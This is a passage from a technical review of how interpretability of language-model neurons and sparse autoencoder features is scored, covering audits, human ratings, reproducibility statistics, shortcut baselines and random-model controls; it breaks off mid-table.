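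Top-and-random sampling also makes it possible to get a positive score without using the explanation. OpenAI's released data list each neuron's five top excerpts first. Chen tried a rule that predicts activity on every token of those five excerpts and none on the others. It averaged 0.227 and beat GPT-4's simulation on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 had no information about the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this rule, and it had some success at picking out the right tokens within an excerpt. A score of 0.8 is far above what the rule usually gets. But a score of 0.2 is weak evidence that an explanation contains anything useful, and Chen recommends that researchers publish the best score from a rule that ignores the explanation next to their own.

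It also helps to publish scores on random excerpts alongside the top-and-random scores, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) does. Rarely active units score poorly on random excerpts, so neither score is enough by itself.

### An audit of the highest-scoring neurons

Huang and colleagues checked whether the explanations scoring above 0.8 are accurate. They describe these neurons as the top 0.6%, having counted about 1,700 out of 307,200 (0.55%) with a score of at least 0.8. OpenAI's announcement implies about 0.3%, which is 1,000 divided by the same total, but this is a minimum because OpenAI had said "over 1,000".

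The team picked 300 of the 1,700 neurons at random and built two sets of test sentences for each. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each, then checked whether the neuron was active on those words. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them. They also checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

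On average, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. So a neuron stayed inactive on about a third of the examples that its explanation describes, and the explanation missed half of the examples that activate it. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect explanation, averaged 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00. The explanations are therefore informative but far from accurate.

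Some of GPT-4's explanations were plausible but missed what the neuron was responding to. It explained one neuron as "days of the week", but the neuron is also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow "on", and the days it fails to respond to don't have "on" before them. The neuron seems to respond to a grammatical pattern that days of the week often appear in. Another neuron had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but it was about as active on words such as "drastic" and "enormous". In most of the mistakes, the neuron also responded to a second concept unrelated to the explanation.

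The wording of explanations also adds uncertainty. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or just the ingredients of a pizza, and precision and recall can change with the answer.

The audit also depends on a cutoff, because it counts a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero. This is a harsh test of recall for explanations that GPT-4 wrote from the strongest activations. Recall might well be higher if only strong activations counted, as it was for the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied. But a higher cutoff wouldn't help explanations that are too broad. It can't raise their precision, because the neuron would be active on no more of the described examples than before.

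### Testing whether the neurons affect the output

Even an accurate description of when a neuron is active wouldn't show what the neuron does. OpenAI made this point with the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations by swapping activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. Suppose GPT-4 has explained a neuron as "years". The researchers run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but give the neuron the activation it had for the 2000 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

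They ran such tests for common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of GPT-4's explanations. For each concept, they ranked the neurons in three ways: at random, by the score of the matching explanations, and by how closely each neuron's activation tracked the concept in the test inputs. They then swapped anywhere from the top 1% of neurons to all of them.

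On most tasks, with numbers as the exception, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. Ranking neurons by their activations worked much better, so the tests could find neurons that matter. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in that ranking produced 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

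The explained neurons might still matter in tasks that nobody tried, or several neurons might contribute to the same function, so that swapping one makes no difference. The experiment also covered a wide range of explanations and didn't specifically test the 300 neurons in the audit. Still, it is strong evidence against using the explanations to find which neurons to edit when a model behaves badly. Judging by these results, someone who picked neurons by their explanations would usually do no better than chance.

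OpenAI also warned that even explanations with high scores could fail badly on unusual text.

### Deleting and adding labels

Two tests from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* can also check the scoring itself. Only five of the 18 scores that Oikarinen and colleagues examined passed both. The missing-labels test deletes half of the correct labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow, and the extra-labels test doubles the labels to imitate one that is too broad.

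The researchers put all 18 scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted a score as falling if it dropped by more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall for over 90% of neurons in both tests. They applied this rule to real neurons from vision and language models, and to simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. The five that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC, which summarises precision at every level of recall. Here is how often some of the scores fell for real neurons.

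| Score | Fell after deleting labels | Fell after adding labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fails |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fails |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Correlation, inputs sampled evenly | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 88% | 60% | Fails |

OpenAI's formula passes, but its way of choosing inputs does not, because the wrong labels are as rare as the concept itself. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of the most activating inputs and 25 random ones. If a concept appears in 0.2% of inputs, doubling the labels adds wrong ones to another 0.2%, and there is only about a 5% chance that any of the 25 random inputs has one. The other 95% of samples contain no wrong labels, so the score can't fall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains the low F1 scores that Huang and colleagues found.

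They also checked how well each score separates correct from wrong explanations of neurons whose function is known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88 with evenly sampled inputs, the best result of any score, and 0.66 with top-and-random inputs.

The number of scores that pass also depends on a cutoff. If a score had to drop for over 95% of neurons instead of 90%, IoU and F1 would fail and only three scores would pass. At 89%, a sixth score would pass. Top-and-random correlation fails at all three cutoffs, so the conclusion about OpenAI's sampling doesn't depend on which one is used.

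### A sound score and a justified cutoff

Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient. A sound score gets worse when an explanation gets worse, so it is useful for comparing two explanations of the same neuron, but it doesn't establish how high a score must be before someone can rely on the explanation. If OpenAI had computed the correlation on evenly sampled text, its score would have been sound by this standard, but 0.8 would still have been an arbitrary threshold.

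The cutoff would be justified only if it marked a real difference in accuracy. The audit by Huang and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between the explanation score and F1 was −0.1, so raising the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.9 would probably not have picked out more accurate explanations. The weak correlation is partly to be expected, since a pattern is harder to detect in the narrow range of scores between 0.8 and 1.

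The audit also included no neurons below 0.8, so it can't show whether the explanations get noticeably worse there. A stronger test would measure precision and recall for a few hundred neurons from each part of the scale. It would have to repeat the scoring with different excerpts, because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that such choices cause most of the variation in automated scores. It would also have to include models with random weights for comparison, since Chen notes that automated scores can be high for those as well. If accuracy rose gradually along the scale, publishing the whole distribution of scores would be more informative than publishing a single percentage.

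## Human and automated ratings of features, and whether they repeat

Researchers can ask a person whether a unit makes sense instead of relying on automated scores. When Bricken and colleagues published their SAE in 2023, they trusted human judgement more than any metric they had. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means he couldn't even guess what the neuron represented.

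Such a large gap would probably survive most changes to the scoring. Features also did better than neurons in an automated test. The researchers gave Claude an explanation of a unit and asked which words the unit makes the model more likely to produce next. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% of the time for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. These results are good evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons, but it's much harder to use the ratings to work out what percentage of features are interpretable.

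### A cutoff of 8 out of 14

Jermyn first interpreted each unit using the text that activates it and the words it makes more likely to come next. He then gave points on five criteria.

| What he rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the activating text fits the interpretation | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted words fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted words don't fit, whether their effects clearly differ in size from those of the words that do | 0–1 |
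| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14 rather than 15 because a unit whose promoted words all fit can't get the extra point for separating them from words that don't.

Bricken and colleagues thought that their earlier work had focused too much on the strongest activations, which can make a polysemantic neuron look as if it has one meaning. So they divided the activation range of each feature and neuron, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals. Jermyn scored intervals separately, checking whether the text in each one fitted his interpretation of the whole feature or neuron. The work was slow, and he scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, or about 2.5 each.

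The researchers wrote that, "very subjectively", they found features quite interpretable if they scored above 8. Only one of the five ratings, worth up to 5 points, is about whether the text in a particular interval fits the interpretation. The other four can add up to 9 points, so an interval can pass even if none of its text fits, provided that the interpretation is confident and specific and the promoted words fit it. This is an extreme case, and there's no sign that it was common. A score of 12, the median for features, requires at least 3 of the 5 points for fitting text.

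The median score of 12 also gives some idea of how much the cutoff matters. At least half of the feature intervals pass a cutoff of "above 8", while at most half would pass "above 12". The published medians are compatible with 55%, 70% or 95% of the intervals being quite interpretable.

### Where the 70% came from

Some accounts of the study give a percentage. In *A Review of Towards Monosemanticity*, a post on the website of the AI evaluation company Galileo, Bronsdon writes that human raters found 70% of the features interpretable. The paper doesn't give this figure in its account of the human ratings. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, mentions a blinded human evaluator, and the version that Bricken and colleagues posted on a forum adds only that features scored much higher than neurons. It's unclear who first published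 the 70% figure.

Bronsdon also gets basic facts about the study wrong, which is a reason to doubt the percentage. He describes features from the sixth layer of GPT-2 Small, but Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model they had trained themselves. He counts nearly 15,000 features, but the dictionary they analysed most closely had 4,096. He also reports high agreement among the raters, although the study had only one rater.

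More careful writers have also got details wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular and otherwise helpful explanation, says that the team graded 412 real and simulated neurons (its term for features is "simulated neurons"). The team actually graded 412 intervals, and there were 162 units.

### Two corrections to 70%

Suppose that somebody repeated the rating and really did find that 70% of the features were interpretable. The figure would still need two corrections.

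The 70% figure leaves out the 460 inactive or extremely rare features that Bricken and colleagues had set aside. If 70% of the other 3,636 are interpretable and none of the 460 are, then 2,545 features, or 62% of the dictionary, are interpretable. The assumption about the 460 is close to what the researchers believed, since they found almost none of the extremely rare features interpretable. They also suspected that these features were a by-product of training the SAE and didn't correspond to anything in the language model. If so, 70% is the better estimate for the features that the model really uses, while 62% is the better estimate of the chance that a feature picked at random from the dictionary is interpretable.

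The sample size matters because raters can only look at a small part of a dictionary. If 70 out of 100 randomly chosen features pass, the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 78%. Correcting for excluded features would lower this range to between 54% and 69% of the whole dictionary. Halving the width of the interval would take a sample of about 400 features.

Activation intervals from the same feature aren't independent, so counting all 412 as separate observations would make the confidence interval too narrow. If Jermyn has found a convincing interpretation of a feature, all its activation intervals are likely to score well, partly because they share up to 9 points for the interpretation as a whole.

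Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of intervals, m is the average number per unit, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two intervals from the same unit. With 412 intervals, 2.5 per unit and an assumed correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is about 185. The margin of error around 70% would then be 6.6 percentage points instead of 4.4. It would be wider still for the features alone, since some of the 162 units were neurons.

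A margin of error based on the number of features shows how much the result might change if Jermyn rated other features. It doesn't account for disagreement between people, who might rate the same features differently.

### More raters, but few repeated ratings

Later studies used more people. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five raters judged 150 features from one language model, and seven raters judged 192 from another. They answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether a feature was interpretable, without knowing which kind of SAE it came from. Each feature appears to have had only one rater. The ratings can still be used to compare the two kinds of SAE, because strict and lenient raters judged both, but they don't show how often two people would agree about the same feature.

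*Jumping Ahead* (2024) also used five raters and found that features from three kinds of SAE were about equally interpretable. Like the comparison between features and neurons, this result doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a feature "interpretable".

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), online workers rated features from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, while features the researchers chose for their role in a circuit averaged 62.3 for one task and 81.5 for another. Sampling features from circuits will therefore give a more flattering figure than sampling at random. The researchers thought that their choice of workers had affected the ratings, and that a truly random sample of people would have varied more. They also noticed that workers often made the mistake of describing what a text was about ("politics") and overlooking grammatical patterns such as plural nouns.

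*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that many features that look interpretable fail to activate on new text similar to their activating examples. Raters who see only activating text can't detect this problem.

### Scoring the same features again

Automated scoring is cheap enough to repeat, so researchers can measure how much the scores change. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Sinie van der Ben and colleagues at ETH Zürich did this in July 2026 for SAE features from two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They used four scores:

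- Simulation is the correlation between predicted and real activations, as in OpenAI's work on GPT-2.
- Detection measures how well a language model can use the explanation to tell passages that activate the feature from random ones.
- Fuzzing marks some of the tokens in a passage and asks a language model whether they fit the explanation.
- Purity measures whether the passages that activate the feature most strongly are the ones that express the concept.

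The team then changed one part of the procedure at a time. They took text from four collections: the Pile (a mixed collection often used for training), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and computer code. To vary the random draw, they picked 10 passages at random from the 100 that activate a feature most strongly, had a model explain and score the feature, and did this five times. They also had two models write the explanations, and reworded each explanation three times without changing its meaning.

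To summarise how well the scores repeated, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance between features reflects lasting differences, where one feature tends to score higher than another. The variance within features is how much a single feature's score changes from one measurement to the next. The ICC is 1 if no feature's score changes between measurements, and about 0 if a feature's scores differ from each other as much as the scores of unrelated features do. Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC of 0.75 or more good and anything below 0.5 poor. These cutoffs are also conventions, and come from a 2016 guideline in the *Journal of Chiropractic Medicine*.

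Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
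| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The scores repeat fairly well when the passages stay the same and only the wording of the explanations changes, except for fuzzing, which is unreliable throughout. The same model reworded the explanations and scored them, which may make the wording results look better than they should. When the passages change, hardly any of the scores repeat. The most worrying case is the random draw, because there is no reason to prefer one random set of ten passages over another, yet for simulation and purity, a feature's score on one set predicts almost nothing about its score on the next.

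The team also estimated how much of the variation in the scores came from each source. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% and the type of SAE for less than 7%. For purity, the draw accounted for 67% on Pythia-160M and 62% on Apertus-8B. The type of SAE mattered most for detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 11% and the text collection for 50%. The team treats these shares as approximate because it didn't test every combination of choices. Still, a researcher who scores two types of SAE once each, on different random passages, can't tell from a modest difference which type is better.

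A low ICC can result from imprecise measurement or from features whose true scores are nearly alike. Suppose that repeated scores of the same feature have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true scores of the features have a standard deviation of 0.15, the ICC is 0.90. If they have a standard deviation of only 0.02, the ICC is 0.14, although the measurement is just as precise. The low ICC matters little to someone who only wants the average score, but it is a problem for someone with a cutoff in the middle of such a narrow range, because which features pass would depend largely on chance.

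### Steady averages and changing features

Averages can hide all of this. Across the four text collections, the average detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. Van der Ben and colleagues also call the simulation average stable, but that is more debatable because it ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. With a cutoff of 0.6, the average would fail on one collection and pass on another.

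The rankings of individual features changed between random draws, which the averages don't show. For simulation, detection and purity, the lists of the ten highest-scoring features from two draws overlapped about as much as two lists of randomly chosen features would, or less. With 250 features to choose from, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average. A researcher who picks the ten "most interpretable" features for closer study might therefore get an almost entirely different ten from another draw.

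Suppose 30% of features score above a cutoff. If the reliability of the scores is zero, a feature that passes once has the same 30% chance of passing again as any other feature, so only 9% pass twice and 2.7% pass three times. A laboratory that scored the features twice could report 30% both times and conclude that its result had replicated, even though 70% of the features on its first list were missing from the second.

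The table shows what happens at other levels of reliability, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve.

| ICC | Pass in a single round | Pass in both of two rounds | Pass in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 9% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 16% | 44% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 24% | 36% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Even with an ICC of 0.75, the conventional standard for good reliability, a third of the features that pass the first round fail the second. An average over many features can still be accurate, because random errors tend to cancel. But a list of "understood" features, or a plan to monitor particular features because they passed, needs scores that are reliable for each feature.

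### Noise or specialisation

A feature that scores well on computer code and badly on Wikipedia may be a feature for computer code. In that case, the low ICC for text collections would partly reflect real differences between features, and averaging them away would be a mistake. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this, but reply that the scores also don't repeat between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one overlapped less with the top ten on the other than would be expected by chance.

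This answer is good but not conclusive, because the Pile also contains a lot of code and academic writing that C4 mostly lacks. The results for the random draw are stronger evidence of noise. Those passages all came from one collection and were among the 100 that activate the feature most, so specialisation in one kind of text can't explain much of the change.

The choice of text also affects the denominator. In the sample from Pythia-160M, 258 features activated on at least one passage from the Pile, but only 215 did on Wikipedia. Requiring ten activating passages reduced the 258 to 143. For Apertus-8B, the team had to sample 2,000 candidates to get about 250 features that were active enough to score. If 150 of those 250 had good explanations, a claim about "60% of features" would leave out the other roughly 1,750 candidates.

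### Scoring without the explanation

Even a perfectly repeatable score can measure the wrong thing. Chen's October 2026 study beat GPT-4's simulation with a rule that ignores the explanation, and he found similar shortcuts in other tests.

His main example is fuzzing on Neuronpedia, a website for looking up SAE features and their explanations. A typical test has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't. The passages are 17 tokens long, and the website's software usually cuts them so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth token, in the middle. In a sample of 500 features from GPT-2 Small, this was true of 91.3% of the activating passages. The software also marks tokens in each passage, and the marks almost always include the middle token in activating passages but almost never in the others.

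So a rule can answer "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Chen found that this rule had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating passages and on the others) of 0.979. Guessing gives 0.5, and the language models that were given the explanations scored 0.838. Another rule used only the number of marks, which is higher in passages that don't activate the feature (3.6 on average, against 1.9). It scored 0.969.

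Neuronpedia hadn't stored the positions of the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the positions in the non-activating passages were really random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on this reconstruction.

The shortcuts vary between programs. On a small set of newer Neuronpedia tests for another model, the middle-token rule was barely better than guessing, but counting marks scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. The current version of EleutherAI's scoring software always marks the same position in passages that don't activate the feature, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978.

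A fuzzing score of 0.84 can't be taken as proof of a good explanation, since a rule that uses no information about the feature scores higher. These results don't show that the language models used the shortcuts. The models rarely followed the middle-token rule when it gave the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such cases per model.

Chen also built fairer tests for simulation by cutting passages from ordinary web text at random positions. On these tests, the best rule based on position scored only 0.015. Jev, one of his simulators, scored 0.331 when given the right explanations and 0.013 when given explanations of the wrong features. The explanations therefore contain information that a fair test can detect.

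Jev had averaged 0.478 for the same 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages. A cutoff of 0.4 would fall between the two averages. The sets also differ in length and in their mix of passages, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop. The order of the features changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets. Chen's test therefore didn't show that the shortcut changes which features look best.

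That is much better agreement than van der Ben and colleagues found between random draws. One likely reason is that Chen tested the same explanations on different passages, whereas each draw by van der Ben and colleagues also led to a new explanation. If so, much of the noise may come from writing explanations based on ten passages, and showing the explainer more text could reduce it. But the two studies also used different models and scorers, and nobody has yet run an experiment to separate these causes.

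### A reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that every paper with automated scores should report the text collection, the number of activating passages and the method for choosing them, the number of independent draws, the name and version of the model that wrote the explanations, and at least one measure of stability. They also suggest that, before comparing scores, researchers repeat the scoring with new random passages and check that the ICC is at least 0.5 and that the overlap between the top features is at least twice what chance would give.

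The checklist would make papers much easier to compare, but the check is lenient. For lists of ten out of 250 features, twice the chance overlap is about 0.8 shared features, so two lists could meet this criterion while sharing fewer than one feature on average. The team calls passing a minimum condition and doesn't claim that it makes a score valid.

For a paper that reports a percentage, the checklist also needs the cutoff, the number of features left out, the share that pass in every draw, the name of the scoring model, and Chen's comparison with a rule that ignores the explanation. Researchers running human studies could check the reliability of their ratings with little extra work by having a second person rate 50 of the same features without seeing the first person's scores.

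## Scores from random models and random features

A null baseline is the score an interpretation gets when there is nothing learned to find. For some popular metrics, this baseline is high. If features from a model that has learned nothing score 0.85, then a score of 0.85 is no evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights were random numbers. They used the Pythia models, an open family that ranges from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

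- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- a model with every weight matrix refilled with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, except that it keeps the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model)
- a control, which is the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of the embedding every time a token appears, so that "dog" never enters the model the same way twice

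A Llama model wrote explanations of 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and took a fuzzing test on them, where guessing would score 0.5. Across model sizes, the scores for the random models were far closer to those for the trained model than to those for the control.

For the largest model, Heap and colleagues list the scores and token entropies of 16 randomly sampled features from each version. Token entropy is 0 if a feature is active on a single token and rises as its activity spreads over more tokens. These are the averages for the listed features and the number that would pass a cutoff of 0.8.

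| Version of the model | Average score | Features scoring at least 0.8 | Average token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 10 of 16 | 0.33 |
| Before training | 0.84 | 11 of 16 | 0.09 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 13 of 16 | 0.12 |
| Random weights throughout | 0.87 | 13 of 16 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0 of 16 | 0.54 |

With that cutoff, 63% of the trained model's features count as interpretable, compared with 81% for a model made of random numbers. Sixteen features are too few to show that the random models score higher, but the gap between all of these models and the control is much too large to be due to chance.

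The control also rules out a shortcut as the reason for the high scores. Chen found that rules that ignore the explanation can do very well on fuzzing tests. If the Llama model had relied on such a rule, the control's features should have scored well too.

The scores also may not reveal that an SAE is badly designed. On one Pythia model, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with a far smaller dictionary and only four active features at a time. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its interpretability scores were similar.

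### What a random network preserves

In the model with random weights throughout, one feature in a late layer is active only on the word "vegetables", and it scores 0.96. This is possible because the random embedding for "vegetables" is the same every time the word appears and the random layers always apply the same arithmetic to it, so the word remains recognisable. The control removes that consistency, and its scores fall to chance.

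Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical version of this argument. Suppose that the input x is a sum of a few items from a large dictionary D, plus some noise:

x = Dz + noise

where z is a list of mostly zeros that determines which items are present. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves z the same, so there is still sparse structure for an SAE to find. Real networks also contain steps other than simple multiplication. In experiments on small random networks with such steps, the outputs were sometimes even easier to describe sparsely than the inputs. The researchers leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve structure from their input or add some of their own.

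The "vegetables" feature is real and its explanation is correct, so the result doesn't prove that SAE features are imaginary. But the feature reflects the text rather than anything the model learned from it. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may capture much more in trained models than in random ones, and say only that average automated scores don't establish this.

Token entropy does show a difference. It rises through the layers of the trained model and stays low in the random ones. The trained model also has features that are active on many tokens and still score well. One of them has an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.96, and the examples shown for it are mostly house numbers in European street addresses. Recognising a house number takes more than recognising one token. (The explanation, which is about numbers used as identifiers in formal documents, doesn't mention addresses.)

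Bricken and colleagues had already tried a similar control in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. In the shuffled model, the features that made sense were mainly for single tokens. According to Heap and colleagues, the automated scores in that study did separate the trained model from the random one. The two studies used different scores and examined different parts of the model. The later study's SAEs were trained on the residual stream, which carries each token's embedding forward through the layers, and that may make single-token features especially easy to find.

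### Random parts inside the SAE

It's also possible to leave the language model alone and randomise the SAE, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is on a given input, and a decoder, which holds the direction of each feature. The team built three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns.
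- Frozen encoder: the patterns that features respond to are random and stay fixed, while the directions and the activation thresholds learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random and can move a little, as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stays at 0.8 or more.

The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The team measured interpretability by giving each of 200 features a detection score, based on how well a language model sorted 100 passages for that feature. The baselines reached 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

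The second measure was probing, which tests how well the single most relevant feature can classify texts, for example by sentiment. The baselines scored 0.69 against 0.72. The third measure was causal editing, in which the researchers give "Paris" some of the feature activations of "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The baselines scored 0.73 against 0.72.

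These headline figures combine results from different baselines. The individual results for one type of SAE look less even.

| | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on both measures. The team repeated the comparison on another layer and another model, training each SAE three times. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Training the whole SAE usually helps, but often by very little.

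Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the size of the dictionary inflates the probing scores. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will track a concept by chance. *Network Dissection* searches 1,197 concepts for the best match to each unit, so a unit can also match one by chance.

### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. If a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point r, it can be written as

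d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is at right angles to r and training can choose it freely. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any of the random starting points. That is correct, but a soft-frozen direction doesn't have to start near a true feature to carry information about it. By choosing u well, it can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction.

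The learned part probably isn't the whole explanation either. The team raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which cuts the reachable similarity to about 0.3, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

A bigger problem for the interpretability result is that both decoder baselines have a trained encoder. The interpretability score depends on which passages activate a feature, and the encoder determines that, so a soft-frozen SAE's score of 0.87 doesn't show how features that have learned nothing would score. The frozen encoder is much closer to that case, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so the score evidently differs between trained and random encoders.

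The score doesn't measure whether an SAE has found the right directions, which matter to anyone who wants to use a feature to change a model's behaviour. A feature can be active on exactly the right passages even though its direction has changed little from its random initialization.

### Correcting for chance

A common way to allow for a null baseline is to ask how much of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score a method covers:

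corrected score = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

For the interpretability result, this gives (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) = 0.23. This value depends heavily on the baseline, as the averages from the 16 listed Pythia features also show.

| Score | Baseline | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE on Gemma, 0.90 | Guessing, 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Trained SAE on Gemma, 0.90 | Soft-frozen decoder, 0.87 | 0.23 |
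| Trained Pythia model, 0.853 | Control, 0.489 | 0.71 |
| Trained Pythia model, 0.853 | Random weights throughout, 0.867 | −0.11 |

The correction is fair if the baseline differs only in lacking what the claim is about. Someone who claims that learning the directions makes features more interpretable should compare the trained SAE with the soft-frozen one, and 0.23 is a reasonable summary of the gain. But a claim that the features reflect what a model learned needs a baseline from a model that learned nothing. The figure of 0.23 compares two averages and contains no information about individual features, so it doesn't mean that 23% of them are genuine.

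The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. If the language model that sorts the passages missorts 5% of them regardless of the description, the highest possible score is 0.95, and the corrected score rises from 0.23 to 0.38.

When the gap is small, the corrected score is also sensitive to small errors. Because 0.87 and 0.90 are rounded, the true corrected score could be from 0.16 to 0.30. The interpretability scores also come from a single run with 200 features per SAE. If we assume that the scores of individual features have a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap of 0.03 has a margin of error of about 0.02, and the corrected score could be from about 0.08 to 0.38.

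Correcting for a strong baseline can also understate what a trained model has learned. A trained model may well have a feature for "vegetables" that it uses all the time, but because a random model has one too, the correction removes it from the trained model's score. A model with a corrected score near zero may therefore have learned a great deal that the test failed to detect.

### Features planted in artificial data

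Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four types of SAE on the data and gave each one the correct dictionary size and average number of active features, which researchers who study real models don't know.

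A true feature counted as recovered if one of the SAE's directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. This is another cutoff, but the chance level can be estimated easily. The closest of 3,200 random directions to a true feature would typically have a similarity of about 0.35.

In the first test, all the features were equally common. Three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features. One found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, allows the same number of active features for every data point, and it recovered 99.9% of them.

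In the second test, some features were far rarer than others, as in real models. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The second result depends partly on the denominator. The most common features appeared in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, so the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. An SAE that finds exactly those features has recovered 8% of the features or 55% of the activity, and explains 71% of the variance. It misses the rarer features, which makes it poorly suited to finding rare dangerous behaviour.

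The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones, so the team ran the same SAEs on a benchmark with related features. TopK again did best, while the others matched the true features poorly. TopK's success shows that the task is possible, but it may not carry over to language models, since partly random versions of TopK came close to the fully trained one on Gemma, as with the other types.

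### A model with sparse neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) shows that the score can separate models by a wide margin, so it may measure something even if random and trained models can get the same score. The study used a small language model trained on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect the output for any given token, which should push each neuron to specialise.

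They calculated detection scores for 100 neurons from this model and from three dense models, which have no such limit. Each test had 20 passages, half of which activated the neuron.

| Model | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow layers | 0.565 | 0.13 |
| Dense, equally good at predicting text | 0.605 | 0.21 |
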